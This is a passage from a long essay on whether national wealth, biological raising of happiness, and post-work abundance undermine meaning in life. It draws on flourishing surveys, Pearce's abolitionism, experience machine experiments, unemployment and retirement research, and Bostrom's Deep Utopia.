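The relation within countries therefore doesn't rule out that national wealth reduces meaning. It may do so through changes that affect rich and poor citizens alike, such as lower church attendance or grown children moving far away for work. Everyone in B would then find less meaning in life, but the better-off would still find slightly more than their neighbors.

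Religion and happiness show the same reversal in real data. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* notes that religious people are typically happier than others in their own country, but that the most religious countries have lower average happiness. This difference between countries doesn't show that religion makes individuals unhappy.

### Differences in language and answering style

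Part of the gap between countries may come from how people answer. Translators had to find equivalents for "purpose" and "worthwhile" in dozens of languages. VanderWeele and colleagues also warn that people in different countries may use a scale differently, and that the time of year and method of interviewing varied. People often describe themselves more favorably to an interviewer than on a web form, so if web forms were more common in rich countries, they would lower scores there for reasons unrelated to meaning.

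Japanese respondents tend to choose the middle of a scale, which could explain Japan's low score. VanderWeele and colleagues therefore looked at questions with only two possible answers, and Japan still scored very low. This is good evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't rule out modesty, because someone who thinks it boastful to claim a purpose in life will avoid a yes as well as a 9. Japanese respondents also report relatively little pain and anxiety, which fits a reluctance to make strong statements about oneself, whether good or bad.

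The breadth of the results also raises doubts. Indonesia has the highest score of the 22 countries on 14 measures, from gratitude to physical health, and Japan has the lowest on 20. A habit of agreeing, or of not agreeing, with survey questions could produce this pattern. But some of the questions ask what people did in the past month, such as giving to charity, and Indonesia leads and Japan trails on that too. Answering habits probably explain only part of the gap between the two countries.

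*Identifying childhood correlates of adult purpose and meaning across 22 countries* (Kim, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people explained their answers in interviews, those in different countries understood the questions in fairly similar ways. The paper also notes that a person can understand their purpose without doing much about it. A believer whose faith teaches what human life is for may agree with the statement more readily than an atheist who is equally devoted to her patients.

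### Suicide rates

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, wealthier countries in Oishi and Diener's data had higher suicide rates, and their residents were less religious and reported less meaning in life. Suicide rates, unlike survey answers, do not depend on how people use a rating scale. These findings are awkward for the welfare view because people in the same countries report more satisfaction.

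Comparing suicide rates can make rich countries look worse than they are, because many poor countries record causes of death badly, and where religion condemns suicide, a family or doctor may report an accident instead. Even accurate rates could not show that the people who died lacked meaning, or that national wealth was the reason, because these figures too describe whole countries. Suicide is also rare enough that a country's rate could double without much effect on the results of a survey of ordinary life.

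### Religion, family size and education

Oishi and Diener found that religion explained part of the gap in meaning. People in poor countries were more religious, and this still helped explain the gap after the researchers controlled for education, the number of children per woman and individualism. They suggest that religion connects daily events to a larger whole and helps people find meaning in extreme hardship.

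Across the countries in the Global Flourishing Study, people who attend religious services weekly average 8.10 on purpose, and people who never attend average 7.19, a difference of 0.91. Kenya scores 1.86 points higher than Sweden. Even if every Kenyan attended weekly and no Swede ever did, a difference of 0.91 would account for only about half of that gap. Religion may also affect people who don't attend, through festivals, shared beliefs or neighbors who visit the sick.

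The link between attending services and well-being also varies widely by country. On the flourishing index, people in Hong Kong who attend more than once a week score 2.33 points higher than those who never do, but in India the difference is only 0.15 and may be due to chance. Well-being must also explain some of the attendance, because people who already feel that life has a purpose are more likely to go to services.

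*Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* describes a less flattering explanation, in which religion mainly helps people cope with misery. People in harsh conditions turn to it, which raises their sense of meaning without making their lives satisfying. If that is right, people in rich countries lack some of this meaning because they no longer need it to cope. Defenders of the meaning view would answer that people who escape hardship can still lose something valuable that the hardship led them to.

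According to Psychologie Aktuell, people in the wealthier countries Oishi and Diener studied also had more schooling, fewer children and more individualistic attitudes, and each of these was associated with more satisfaction and less meaning. Schooling is unlikely to explain the lower meaning. *Mapping Demographic Variations in Purpose and Meaning Across the World*, which uses the Global Flourishing Study, finds that highly educated people report more purpose and meaning than others, though most high-income countries rank near the bottom. The difference is small, with people who have at least 16 years of education scoring 7.83 on purpose and those with up to eight years scoring 7.65. Smaller families are a more plausible cause, since raising children gives many parents an aim that lasts for decades.

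If countries become less religious because they grow rich, then wealth reduces meaning through the loss of religion. If religion declined for separate reasons that happened to be stronger in rich countries, then wealth did not cause the gap in meaning. Statistically adjusting for religion cannot distinguish these cases, because it shrinks the gap in both. VanderWeele and colleagues think it quite possible that declining religion accounts for much of the divergence between material well-being and other aspects of well-being.

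VanderWeele has also speculated that Japan and Turkey score lowest because they industrialized fast and quickly abandoned traditions that had given people a sense of cohesion. This is doubtful because Poland's economy changed about as abruptly after 1989 as any in the study, yet Poland is among the five countries with the highest overall flourishing.

### Childhood hardship and adult meaning

If hardship gives people a sense of purpose, adults who grew up poor should report more of it. Kim and colleagues tested this by asking adults about their lives at around age 12. They compared those whose families had "got by" with those whose families had lived comfortably or struggled, controlling for other features of childhood. The outcome was each person's average score on the two questions about meaning and purpose.

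Across the 22 countries, adults from comfortable families scored 0.17 points higher than those whose families got by, and adults from families that found it very difficult scored 0.14 lower. Health made a larger difference: people who had been in excellent health scored 0.48 higher than those who had been in good health. People who had suffered abuse scored 0.31 lower, and those who had felt like outsiders in their own family scored 0.29 lower.

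A few countries go against the average. VanderWeele and colleagues report that in the United States and Argentina, adults from families in financial difficulty found more meaning than those whose families got by, and that in Poland, adults from comfortable families found less. Abuse is linked to less meaning almost everywhere. People who had suffered it were more likely than others to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers, but less likely to say that they show love and care for others.

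Some people draw purpose from what they have suffered, but this evidence is a poor basis for valuing hardship. With 22 countries and several kinds of hardship, a few surprising results will appear by chance. Adults who find their lives meaningful may also remember their childhoods differently, and children who died of poverty or illness are missing from the survey. On average, growing up in comfort goes with slightly more meaning, the opposite of the pattern between countries.

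### What would settle the question

The best test would follow the same people and countries as incomes rise. The Global Flourishing Study interviews its participants every year until 2027, and its first two waves of data are now open to the public (Baylor University, *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public*, 2026). Researchers can use them to see whether people find more or less meaning when their finances improve. Comparing each person's answers over time removes fixed differences in language and largely removes differences in answering style.

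Five survey waves are too few to show what happens when a whole country grows richer. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* reports GDP per person of $1,326 in Tanzania and $80,412 in the United States. Purpose is 1.03 points lower in the United States, or about 0.17 for each of the nearly six doublings in GDP per person. A country that grew by 5 percent a year from 2023 to 2027 would become 22 percent richer. Even if wealth caused the entire difference, that country's purpose score should fall by only 0.05 points, which is usually less than the margin of error on one country's average.

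If Gallup asked its 2007 question about meaning again in the same 132 countries, researchers could check whether the share of people answering yes had fallen most where economies grew fastest. They would also need to record religious attendance and family size, to see whether the share fell only where those did. Comparing regions of one country that grew at different speeds would be even better, because their people share a language and much of a culture.

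Until then, age is a crude substitute, because older people in many rich countries grew up with much less. Kim and colleagues found that purpose and meaning rise steadily with age in Sweden, Germany and the United States, as one would expect if growing up with plenty weakened them. But people may simply find more purpose as they get older, and data from a single year cannot separate the two explanations. In Tanzania, Kenya and India, younger people report more purpose and meaning than older people. Japan is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that wealth erodes meaning, because its oldest citizens were children in a poor country and its youngest adults grew up in a rich one, yet they report about the same amount of purpose and meaning.

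## Whether raising happiness directly would be enough

If people drift back toward their own happiness set point after most gains, a society could try to raise the set point itself. The philosopher David Pearce has argued for this since the 1990s. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, he thinks Mill was right that achieving his own reforms would not make him happy, because no improvement in people's surroundings can permanently move their set point.

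In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk published on his website HedWeb, Pearce doubts that even eternal youth and unlimited wealth would make people much happier than hunter-gatherers were. He relies partly on the claim that people are no unhappier six months after an accident paralyzes them than they were before. But disability and unemployment often lower life satisfaction for years, so conditions matter more than he allows. His proposal could still be right, because it requires only that biology limits how happy most people usually are.

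### How a higher baseline would work

Pearce considers three methods. Wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure centers through implanted electrodes, apparently feels as good after two days as after two minutes. He rejects it for now because people in constant bliss would have no reason to raise children or respond to what happens around them. He also rejects existing recreational drugs because the brain counteracts their effects. He hopes instead for drugs that people could take for life at a steady dose.

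Pearce prefers to change genes. Some people are hyperthymic, meaning they are nearly always very happy without being manic. They are energetic, and they still enjoy some days more than others. Pearce wants parents to be able to choose this temperament, or perhaps a much happier one, for their children.

Pearce would raise only *c*, the constant that Frederick and Loewenstein added to the model of the moving reference level for how pleasant an experience is in itself. Suppose a woman's mood runs from −2 on a bad day to 4 on a good one. If *c* rises by 6, it runs from 4 to 10. A bad day is still 6 points worse than a good one, so she still has a reason to fix whatever went wrong. She can still prefer Mozart to Beethoven. She still adapts to a pay rise, but she returns to a higher level.

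Raising a person's happiness directly works only if the top of her range can rise too. If 6 were the best she could feel, her good days and many of her ordinary ones would all score 6, and her mood would no longer help her choose between them. Rayo and Becker's model of bounded happiness implies the same problem. Pearce expects biotechnology to amplify the brain's reward centers, but nobody has shown that this can be done while preserving the differences between good days and ordinary ones.

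The evidence on heredity gives him some support. Happiness is partly heritable, so some people inherit a higher baseline, but heritability estimates don't show which genes are responsible. If thousands of genes each make a tiny difference, changing one would achieve very little. HedWeb's *The Abolition of Suffering* (2026), a revised version of the program, concedes that the program's scientific basis was largely speculative in 2007.

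### A woman with little pain or fear

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher, had hand surgery at the age of 66. Patients usually need strong painkillers after this operation, but she needed only paracetamol. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) traced her insensitivity to pain to two inherited changes. One is a common variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which the body makes and which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is about 8,000 missing letters of DNA next to the gene for FAAH. Her blood contained 70 percent more anandamide than that of four people tested for comparison.

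Cameron scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. Her condition has also harmed her. She often noticed an injury only after smelling her own flesh burning, and she has scars on her arms and hands. As a child she broke an arm while roller-skating and did not know until her mother saw it hanging strangely, as Haseltine (2023) recounts in *No Pain, FAAH-OUT*. She forgets words mid-sentence and misplaces her keys. She reports never panicking, even in a recent road accident.

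Her case shows that someone can have very little distress and still work, marry and raise children, but not that one mutation makes people happy. The questionnaires screen for illness, so a zero means an absence of symptoms, which is fairly common among people without the mutation. Her son inherited the missing stretch of DNA but not the variant, and Habib and colleagues report only that he feels less pain than most people. Attempts to copy part of the effect with drugs that block the enzyme have failed. One drug did not relieve knee arthritis, and another caused acute neurological illness.

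Cameron's condition also differs from what Pearce proposes. He wants to keep signals that serve the same functions as pain and anxiety but do not feel unpleasant, whereas Cameron did not notice her burns because she lacked the signal itself. It is an open question whether a mild dip in a pleasant mood would make someone pull a hand off a stove as fast as agony does, and her case cannot settle it.

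### The experience machine

Even if raising happiness were safe, many philosophers would say that it could not be enough, and their usual reason is a thought experiment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that could make you feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in the tank. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. He asks whether you would plug in for life, and argues as follows:

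1. If only our experiences mattered to us, we would plug in, because the machine offers better ones.
2. We would not plug in.

Therefore something besides our experiences matters to us.

Nozick suggests that we care about more than how our lives feel. We want to do things, not merely feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has long been in the experience machine's tank is brave or kind. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make up. He then imagines a transformation machine that turns us into whoever we wish to be, and a result machine that brings about any result we would have produced in the world. He thinks we would still be dissatisfied, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

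To refute hedonism, the experience machine argument must also get from what matters to us to what is good for us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this step is not a deduction, since most people could value something that has no value in itself. In the better version, the best explanation of most people's refusal to enter the machine is that they care about reality because it is good for them. A critic can therefore attack the argument by finding a better explanation.

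### Reversing the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard proposed that people who think they are living in reality may refuse the machine only because of status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. In an experiment published in 2010, he told undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. Some were told nothing about their real life, some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

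In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his best experiences had come from the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) gave 81 people recruited online a version in which both lives would be equally happy.

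The table combines these results, using the figures for the reversed cases in The Chronicle of Higher Education.

| Version | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original, tested by Weijers | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown | 54% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison | 13% |
| Already in the machine, real life rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Advice to Boris, machine far more pleasant | 45.5% |
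| Advice to Boris, both lives equally pleasant | 90% |

The Monaco result is the best evidence of status quo bias. Half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious, which is hard to explain if people want reality most. But *Experience machine experiments* reports an argument by the philosopher Basil Smith that wanting to keep one's existing relationships may be a reasonable preference rather than a bias. A student who unplugs loses everyone they have ever loved, even if those people were simulated.

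In the reversed cases, as Rowland points out, status quo bias favors the machine, because participants are told they are already in it. The 54 percent who chose to leave are therefore stronger evidence than the figure alone suggests. They chose a life they knew nothing about over the only one they had known, which status quo bias cannot explain, though curiosity might. The samples were also small, with only 24 students answering the prison question.

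Weijers's experiments give a rough estimate of how much the bias matters. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the final version with Boris. Removing distractions, such as the need to wake every two years and pick new experiences, accounted for 16 points. Choosing for a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality added another 12. The bias therefore explains only some of the refusals. Many people also ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers are no better at following them. In a study by Löhr, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such failures of imagination affected 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39 percent of other people.

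Weijers concludes that his final version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters to welfare. Rowland thinks this concedes too much to hedonists. Someone who values both pleasure and reality could still send Boris to the machine because it is much more pleasant, just as the students preferred the machine to prison. When pleasure was equal, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality.

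Rowland's result has weaknesses too. Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference. The bigger problem is that choosing reality in his version meant giving up no pleasure, so even a hedonist with slight doubts should choose it in case it matters. His experiment shows that most people think reality is worth something, and Weijers's shows that many would give it up for enough pleasure. Neither supports the old view that the machine by itself refutes hedonism. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025) goes further and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences. But those users know that the world is virtual and can meet real people there, so their situation is very different from the tank.

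### What each case gives up

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a third kind of artificial happiness. The government gives its citizens soma, a drug that removes any unpleasant feeling and leaves no hangover. Soma users still live in the real world, at least at ordinary doses, and most of them have jobs, but they lose the reason to do anything about a bad feeling. A worker who might have complained takes a tablet instead. When Linda is dying in a hospital, heavily drugged, her son John weeps at her bedside, and the nurse worries that his grief will upset children who are there to learn not to mind death.

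| Case | Contact with reality | Effort of one's own | Fitting response to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Wireheading | Mostly lost | Lost | Lost |
| Soma | Kept at low doses | Weakened | Lost |
| Higher baseline with differences kept | Kept | Kept | Disputed |

Nozick's reasons for staying out of the tank do not apply to the last row. A woman with a higher baseline still writes her own novel, which may be bad, and has real friends, who may leave her. There is also a fact about whether she is brave or kind. If all she gives up is low mood, premise 2 of the argument has no obvious counterpart, since few people would refuse to have been born with the temperament of their most cheerful friend.

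An experiment by Hindriks and Douven points the same way. When they replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive, the share who would accept rose from 29 to 53 percent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is a different question, because the pill threatens the fit between feelings and circumstances rather than contact with the world. That difference is a good reason not to use the pill to defend the machine or the machine to criticize Pearce. By contrast, only 5.3 percent of participants in a study by Inglis thought a future in which every sentient being was connected to a machine that gave constant pure pleasure would be good. That scenario is close to universal wireheading, which Pearce does not recommend.

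People who oppose a higher baseline may be showing status quo bias themselves. Under a test devised by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, anyone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good and, if not, why the present level happens to be the best one. Few people would want to make everyone gloomier. Opponents of a higher baseline could still answer that evolution has set our moods to suit the dangers and losses we face, and Cameron's burns are some evidence for this.

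### Whether happy people could still grieve

The remaining objection is that happiness should fit the life it responds to. In a later discussion of the experience machine, Nozick wrote that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". An emotion is fitting when its object deserves it, as a real danger deserves fear. If happiness works this way, someone who is happy whatever happens is misjudging their own life.

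Gregory (2026), in *Take in Your Hen*, shows that it is hard to say how happy a given life should make someone. The natural rule, that happiness should be proportional to how good one's circumstances are, implies that nobody should ever be happy. Happiness has an upper limit and goodness has none, so every actual life would be a negligible fraction as good as the best possible one. Fixing a level of goodness that deserves maximum happiness does not help much. Suppose real lives range from 5 to 10 units of goodness. If the level is set at 1,000, almost no happiness is ever fitting. If it is set at 2, everyone should be close to bliss all the time and hardly notice whether things improve. Gregory concludes that the standard has to change with a person's circumstances. Clean water deserves great joy when it first arrives in a village and less once it is normal.

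Gregory defends adaptation by arguing that no fixed amount of happiness is the right response to a given life. This also helps Pearce, since it implies that a higher baseline is not a mistake in itself. But people who are always near their maximum cannot respond properly to good news. Gregory also holds that bad circumstances deserve unhappiness, so a prisoner facing torture and death would be right to be miserable. If the descendants Pearce imagines always feel good, only less so when things go badly, they never respond to bad circumstances as Gregory thinks they should.

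Grief is the hardest case. *Grief and Recovery*, by Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder, discusses someone who recovers within two or three months of the death of a spouse she loved. They try to answer the worries that such a recovery shows he mattered little to her or amounts to abandoning him. Gregory's reasoning suggests one answer, that sadness has to fade if people are to respond to whatever happens next. But neither argument covers a widow who never suffers at all. Kagan thinks that when someone knows a loved one has died, it is better to be pained by the loss than indifferent to it.

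A widow with a higher baseline can still care that her husband has died. Suppose her mood falls from 9 to 5. She thinks about him constantly, cannot concentrate, cancels her plans and looks after their children. She does not suffer, but she does almost everything else we expect of someone who loved him. Many dying people hope that their families will miss them but will not be in pain, which suggests that the missing matters more than the pain. Still, if she felt happier at the funeral than most people feel on a good day, it would be hard to believe that she had taken in his death.

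Raising the baseline does not require accepting this. If the death lowered the widow's mood by 13 points instead of 4, she would fall from 9 to −4, and later recover to a higher level than she would have reached without the raised baseline. This version gives up Pearce's aim of abolishing suffering, but it would remove most ordinary misery. It also avoids the fault in soma, because people would still feel bad about things that deserve it, such as the death of a spouse.

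Ordinary care raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since worry often makes a parent check on a feverish child. Researchers could learn something about this by comparing how naturally cheerful people and others of the same age respond to a death or a child's illness. Cameron's scores cannot settle the question, because the questionnaires do not measure whether she feels the right things at the right times.

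### What each view should say

Hedonists who hold the welfare view should welcome a higher baseline. Suppose the neutral point is 2 and people live 73 years. At a constant score of 5 they accumulate 219 points each above neutral, and at 8 they accumulate 438. If their score stayed at 5, they would have to live to 146 to gain as much. Hedonists should also accept the experience machine, once others no longer depend on the person inside, and can criticize soma only if something else would produce more pleasure or less pain. Defenders of the welfare view who count friendship and knowledge as part of welfare can accept the higher baseline and reject the machine and soma. For both groups, though, the case for abundance changes, because if biology can raise happiness without more wealth, people need wealth mainly for health, safety and freedom.

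Defenders of the adaptation view have the strongest reason to support raising happiness directly, because it is the one kind of improvement that adaptation would not undo. The ladder question might miss this improvement, because people who had felt wonderful since birth would picture an even better life as the top of the ladder and might still answer 7. Reports of how people felt at particular moments would be a better measure, although they also depend on how people use the scale. Defenders also shouldn't treat biology as a substitute for reform, because Rogini would still need her cure even if she had been born cheerful.

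On the meaning view, a higher baseline of happiness does not threaten flourishing, but it is not enough for it. The gods' injection made Sisyphus love rolling stones. A higher baseline would only make him less miserable, and he could still notice that the work achieves nothing and want something better. It might even help, since depressed people often cannot care about anything. Mill could hardly enjoy music or books in the winter of 1826, and a better mood might have spared him most of that. He would still have needed something to live for once his reforms were complete.

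## Whether purpose survives when little needs doing

Mill feared that people would stop enjoying life once reformers had succeeded, and the economist John Maynard Keynes had a similar fear about economic growth. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the most advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, barring major wars and rapid population growth. People might always want to outdo their neighbors, but they would have met the needs that don't depend on what their neighbors have. Keynes dreaded this change because he thought evolution had fitted human instincts to the struggle for subsistence, so people would lose their traditional purpose when that struggle ended. Their permanent problem would then be how to use their leisure to live well.

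Keynes based this fear on impressions of a few groups. He thought nervous breakdowns were common among well-off men's wives, who no longer had to cook and mend but could find nothing more amusing to do. He called the idle rich an "advance guard" for everyone else, and judged that most of those without duties or ties had failed badly at leisure. He expected people to do better with practice, and thought a fifteen-hour week would keep them contented in the meantime. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, however, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the later gains in productivity. No rich country has yet reached a fifteen-hour week, so the evidence has to come from people who stopped working for other reasons.

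### Income, status and necessity

People who lose a job usually lose income and status along with their daily tasks. Abundance would take away only the need to do the tasks, since everyone would have plenty and nobody would look down on people without jobs if hardly anyone had one.

| Group | Income | Status | Need to earn a living | Need for other things they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed workers | Mostly lost | Lost | Remains | Remains |
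| Retired people | Partly lost | Mostly kept | Gone | Remains |
| People in a society without paid work | Kept | Kept | Gone | Remains |
| People in a society where machines do everything better | Kept | Kept | Gone | Mostly gone |

Unemployed workers need to earn a living but cannot, which is almost the opposite of not needing to. Their misery is therefore a poor guide to life in an ideal society, although people often cite it as evidence.

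The most famous evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. According to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*, a team from Vienna studied it from November 1931 to May 1932, when unemployment affected about three quarters of its families. The villagers had far more free time than before, yet they read very little and their political and debating clubs disappeared. Of 100 men, 88 carried no watch, and families were late even for meals.

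Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the team's book, later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a collective purpose, status and identity, regular contact with people outside the family, required activity, and a structure for the day, week and year (summarized in Bähr et al., 2023). She thought that people need all five, and that the unemployed do not enjoy their leisure because they lack these things. But the villagers were also poor and in worsening health, so we cannot tell from the study how much harm the empty days did by themselves. The German panel's finding on unemployment has the same limitation, because those workers had lost pay and standing too.

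### Paying people with and without work

An experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh comes closer to separating work from pay. The refugees are not allowed to take formal jobs, and those in the study spent about eight hours a day on activities such as napping or sitting idle. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups. One group worked about three days a week for two months, walking around their part of the camp four times a day and recording what their neighbors were doing. A second group got the same money just for answering a weekly survey. The third got only a small fee for the survey.

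The job raised well-being by 0.21 on an index that combines depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures. The money alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. After eight weeks, 69 percent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Most of them still chose the unpaid work when they could have earned about $2.50 for an easier activity.

Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the company of others or the benefit to the community explained the gain, and the job did not change how people spent the rest of their day. But the workers felt more valuable to their families than people who received the same money without working. If that feeling explains the gain, abundance might threaten it, because a family that already has everything does not need a breadwinner. However, the refugees had very few other ways to be useful, and 78 percent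 of them met the threshold for depression at the start. People with schools, gardens and sports clubs might replace a job much more easily.

Ninety years after the original study, researchers returned to Marienthal to test the effects of offering unemployed people work. From 2020 to 2024 the public employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched 62 residents into similar pairs and drew lots to decide which member of each pair would start four months earlier. Most of the jobs were in a new social enterprise, where people renovated furniture, tended public gardens or helped older residents. No one offered a job after the programme's training turned it down.

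In February 2021, when only the first group had started work, its members scored 0.68 on a 0 to 1 scale of the benefits that work provides, compared with 0.57 for those still waiting. Relief from financial strain rose most, by 0.20, and social recognition rose by 0.14. Collective purpose rose by 0.06 and time structure by 0.05, both small enough to be due to chance. The program increased average income from €888 to €1,280 a month, so money may explain much of the overall gain. Kasy and Lehner found a similar gain a year later when they compared the participants with unemployed people in nearby towns.

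This is good evidence for job guarantees but weak evidence about purpose. Only 43 people answered the questions about what work provides, which is too few to rule out either no effect on purpose or quite a large one. The jobs were also useful to the town, so the results cannot show whether people would benefit from work that nobody needed.

### Purpose after retirement

Retired people are a better comparison for life under abundance than the unemployed, because many have a pension and few people think less of them for not working. In *The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, people outside the labor force, such as retirees, students and homemakers, reported less time structure, social contact, collective purpose and activity than employees did. Even unskilled manual workers reported more of these than people without jobs. Employees and people outside the labor force did not differ significantly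 in status.

Similarly, Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, found in a sample of 558 people in Hawaii that fully retired people reported less purpose than those still working. Partly retired people reported as much as workers did. According to *Does Being Active Mean Being Purposeful in Older Adulthood?* (2020), sense of purpose declines faster among retired people, though less so among those with active hobbies.

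In all of these surveys, losing a sense of purpose may have led people to retire, rather than the reverse, and illness or bereavement may have caused both. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* addresses this problem using the age rules of Social Security, the American state pension. Americans can claim a reduced pension from age 62 and a full one from an age between 65 and 67 that depends on their year of birth. Many people retire at these ages, but reaching them should not otherwise change anyone's sense of purpose. The study followed 8,113 people and estimated the effect of retirement in three ways.

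| Comparison | Effect on purpose (SD) |
|---|---|
| Retired people and workers, allowing for age | −0.21 |
| The same people before and after retiring | −0.08 |
| People who retired because they reached a pension age | +0.32 |

The last estimate is imprecise, with a range from 0.07 to 0.57, but it reverses the earlier finding. Relief from money worries thanks to the pension seems unlikely to explain the rise in people's sense of purpose, because the estimate was still 0.29 after the researchers allowed for changes in income, health and marriage.

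The gain in purpose was 0.37 SD in the first four years of retirement and 0.20 SD in the next four, though the later estimate is also consistent with zero. The gain applies mainly to people with unsatisfying jobs. Compared with the whole sample, people who retired at 62 because of the pension were 44 percent less likely to have been very satisfied at work and 36 percent less likely to have a college degree. Someone who loves their work, such as a surgeon who enjoys operating, may find less purpose in retirement.

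Retired people also seem to use their time to see others. Atalay, Staneva and Zhu (2026), in *Integration or Isolation?*, applied the same method to Australians aged 50 to 75. Retirement raised their scores by about 0.5 standard deviations on a scale of 12 activities, such as keeping in touch with friends, volunteering and going to community events. It did not change how much they trusted other people.

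These results suggest that Keynes was too gloomy about people who no longer have to earn a living. But retirees can still care for grandchildren or run a charity that would close without them, and they can look back on decades of work. A 25-year-old who had never been needed for anything would be in a very different position.

### When nothing at all needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers an extreme case in which people develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and use it safely and well. People would then live in what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

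Bostrom distinguishes two ways human effort could become redundant. One is shallow redundancy, the end of paid work. As the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks a society could cope with this by developing a leisure culture, in which people learn to enjoy conversation, nature, art, sport and spiritual life. Bostrom gives historical examples of such cultures, and Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive. Evidence from retirement also supports Bostrom's view.

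Deep redundancy would also remove the practical point of what people do in their free time. People would not need to jog to stay healthy, because tiny robots could condition their bodies during sleep. They would not need to study to learn if AI could edit knowledge directly into the brain. Even raising children would lose much of its practical point if machines could meet a child's needs better than any parent. This would undermine the leisure culture, since people would have plenty of time but no practical reason to do one thing rather than another.

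### Bostrom's five defenses

Bostrom offers five defenses against deep redundancy, each adding something the earlier ones lack. The first is pleasure, since a society with such technology could make people feel wonderful without the damage that drugs do. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a walk in the woods that combines the joy of a child's birth with the thrill of a great scientific discovery. Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss this just because it reminds them of drugs. Such pleasure would at least ensure that nobody had to be bored or miserable, but it has the faults of wireheading and gives nobody anything to do.

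The next defense is the texture of experience, meaning what an experience is like beyond being pleasant. People with enhanced minds could understand art and scientific truths far better than anyone does now, even if they could not add to either. Bostrom is unsure whether they would run out of interesting art over a billion years, but suggests that they could slightly change what they find interesting. Simpler pleasures would not require this change, since a 200-year-old's 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Fischer argued much the same about repeatable pleasures.

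People could also do things for their own sake. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British aristocrat who walks his dog, plays snooker and reads a novel by the fire. A machine could walk the dog, but he enjoys the walk. Keynes would have approved, because he thought people overrated purpose. He mocked the "purposive" man who cares less for his cat than for its kittens, and less for them than for the kittens' kittens. Still, the aristocrat has nothing to work toward, and critics who worry about purpose want more than pleasant activities.

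Bostrom's fourth defense is artificial purpose, in which people could take on goals to have something to strive for, such as climbing Everest without help from machines. They could also arrange for others to need their success. Suppose Ann promises to be sad unless Ben reaches the summit, and alters her own brain if necessary to keep her word. Ben then climbs partly for her sake, and Ann has done him a favor by giving him a reason. Astral Codex Ten criticizes this as gimmicky and offers the World Cup as a more natural example, since a national team plays for millions of people who care about the result.

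Social and cultural entanglement, the last defense, comes closest to restoring real necessity, because some tasks require a particular person. A robot cannot fast on Yom Kippur on a believer's behalf. A grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her does not get her wish if a machine recites her name, and a boy who wants his father at his school concert would not be satisfied with a more attentive listener. People will need one another as long as they care who does something, and not only whether it gets done.

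This defense depends on people continuing to care. A child who grew up with an endlessly patient machine might miss his father less. Astral Codex Ten raises similar doubts about religion. If enhanced minds could establish which religion was true, worship might feel like a routine obligation, and people whose needs were all met might have little to pray for.

### What Hammerton thinks is missing

Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia might contain less meaning than life today, but thinks its pleasures and beauty might make up for this. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning. Without such an account, nobody can tell whether they would make up for the loss. Wolf doubted that such comparisons always have an answer.

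Bostrom also questions whether the utopians would lack meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed toward what is good in a way that actually produces value, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating good things might be enough, and that his utopia would offer more opportunities for this than our world does. In his own theory, meaning comes from a purpose that encompasses a person's life and reaches beyond it. Hammerton thinks the theory plausible, but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against rivals. Wolf's account, for example, requires active engagement with what a person loves, so admiration alone would probably not satisfy it.

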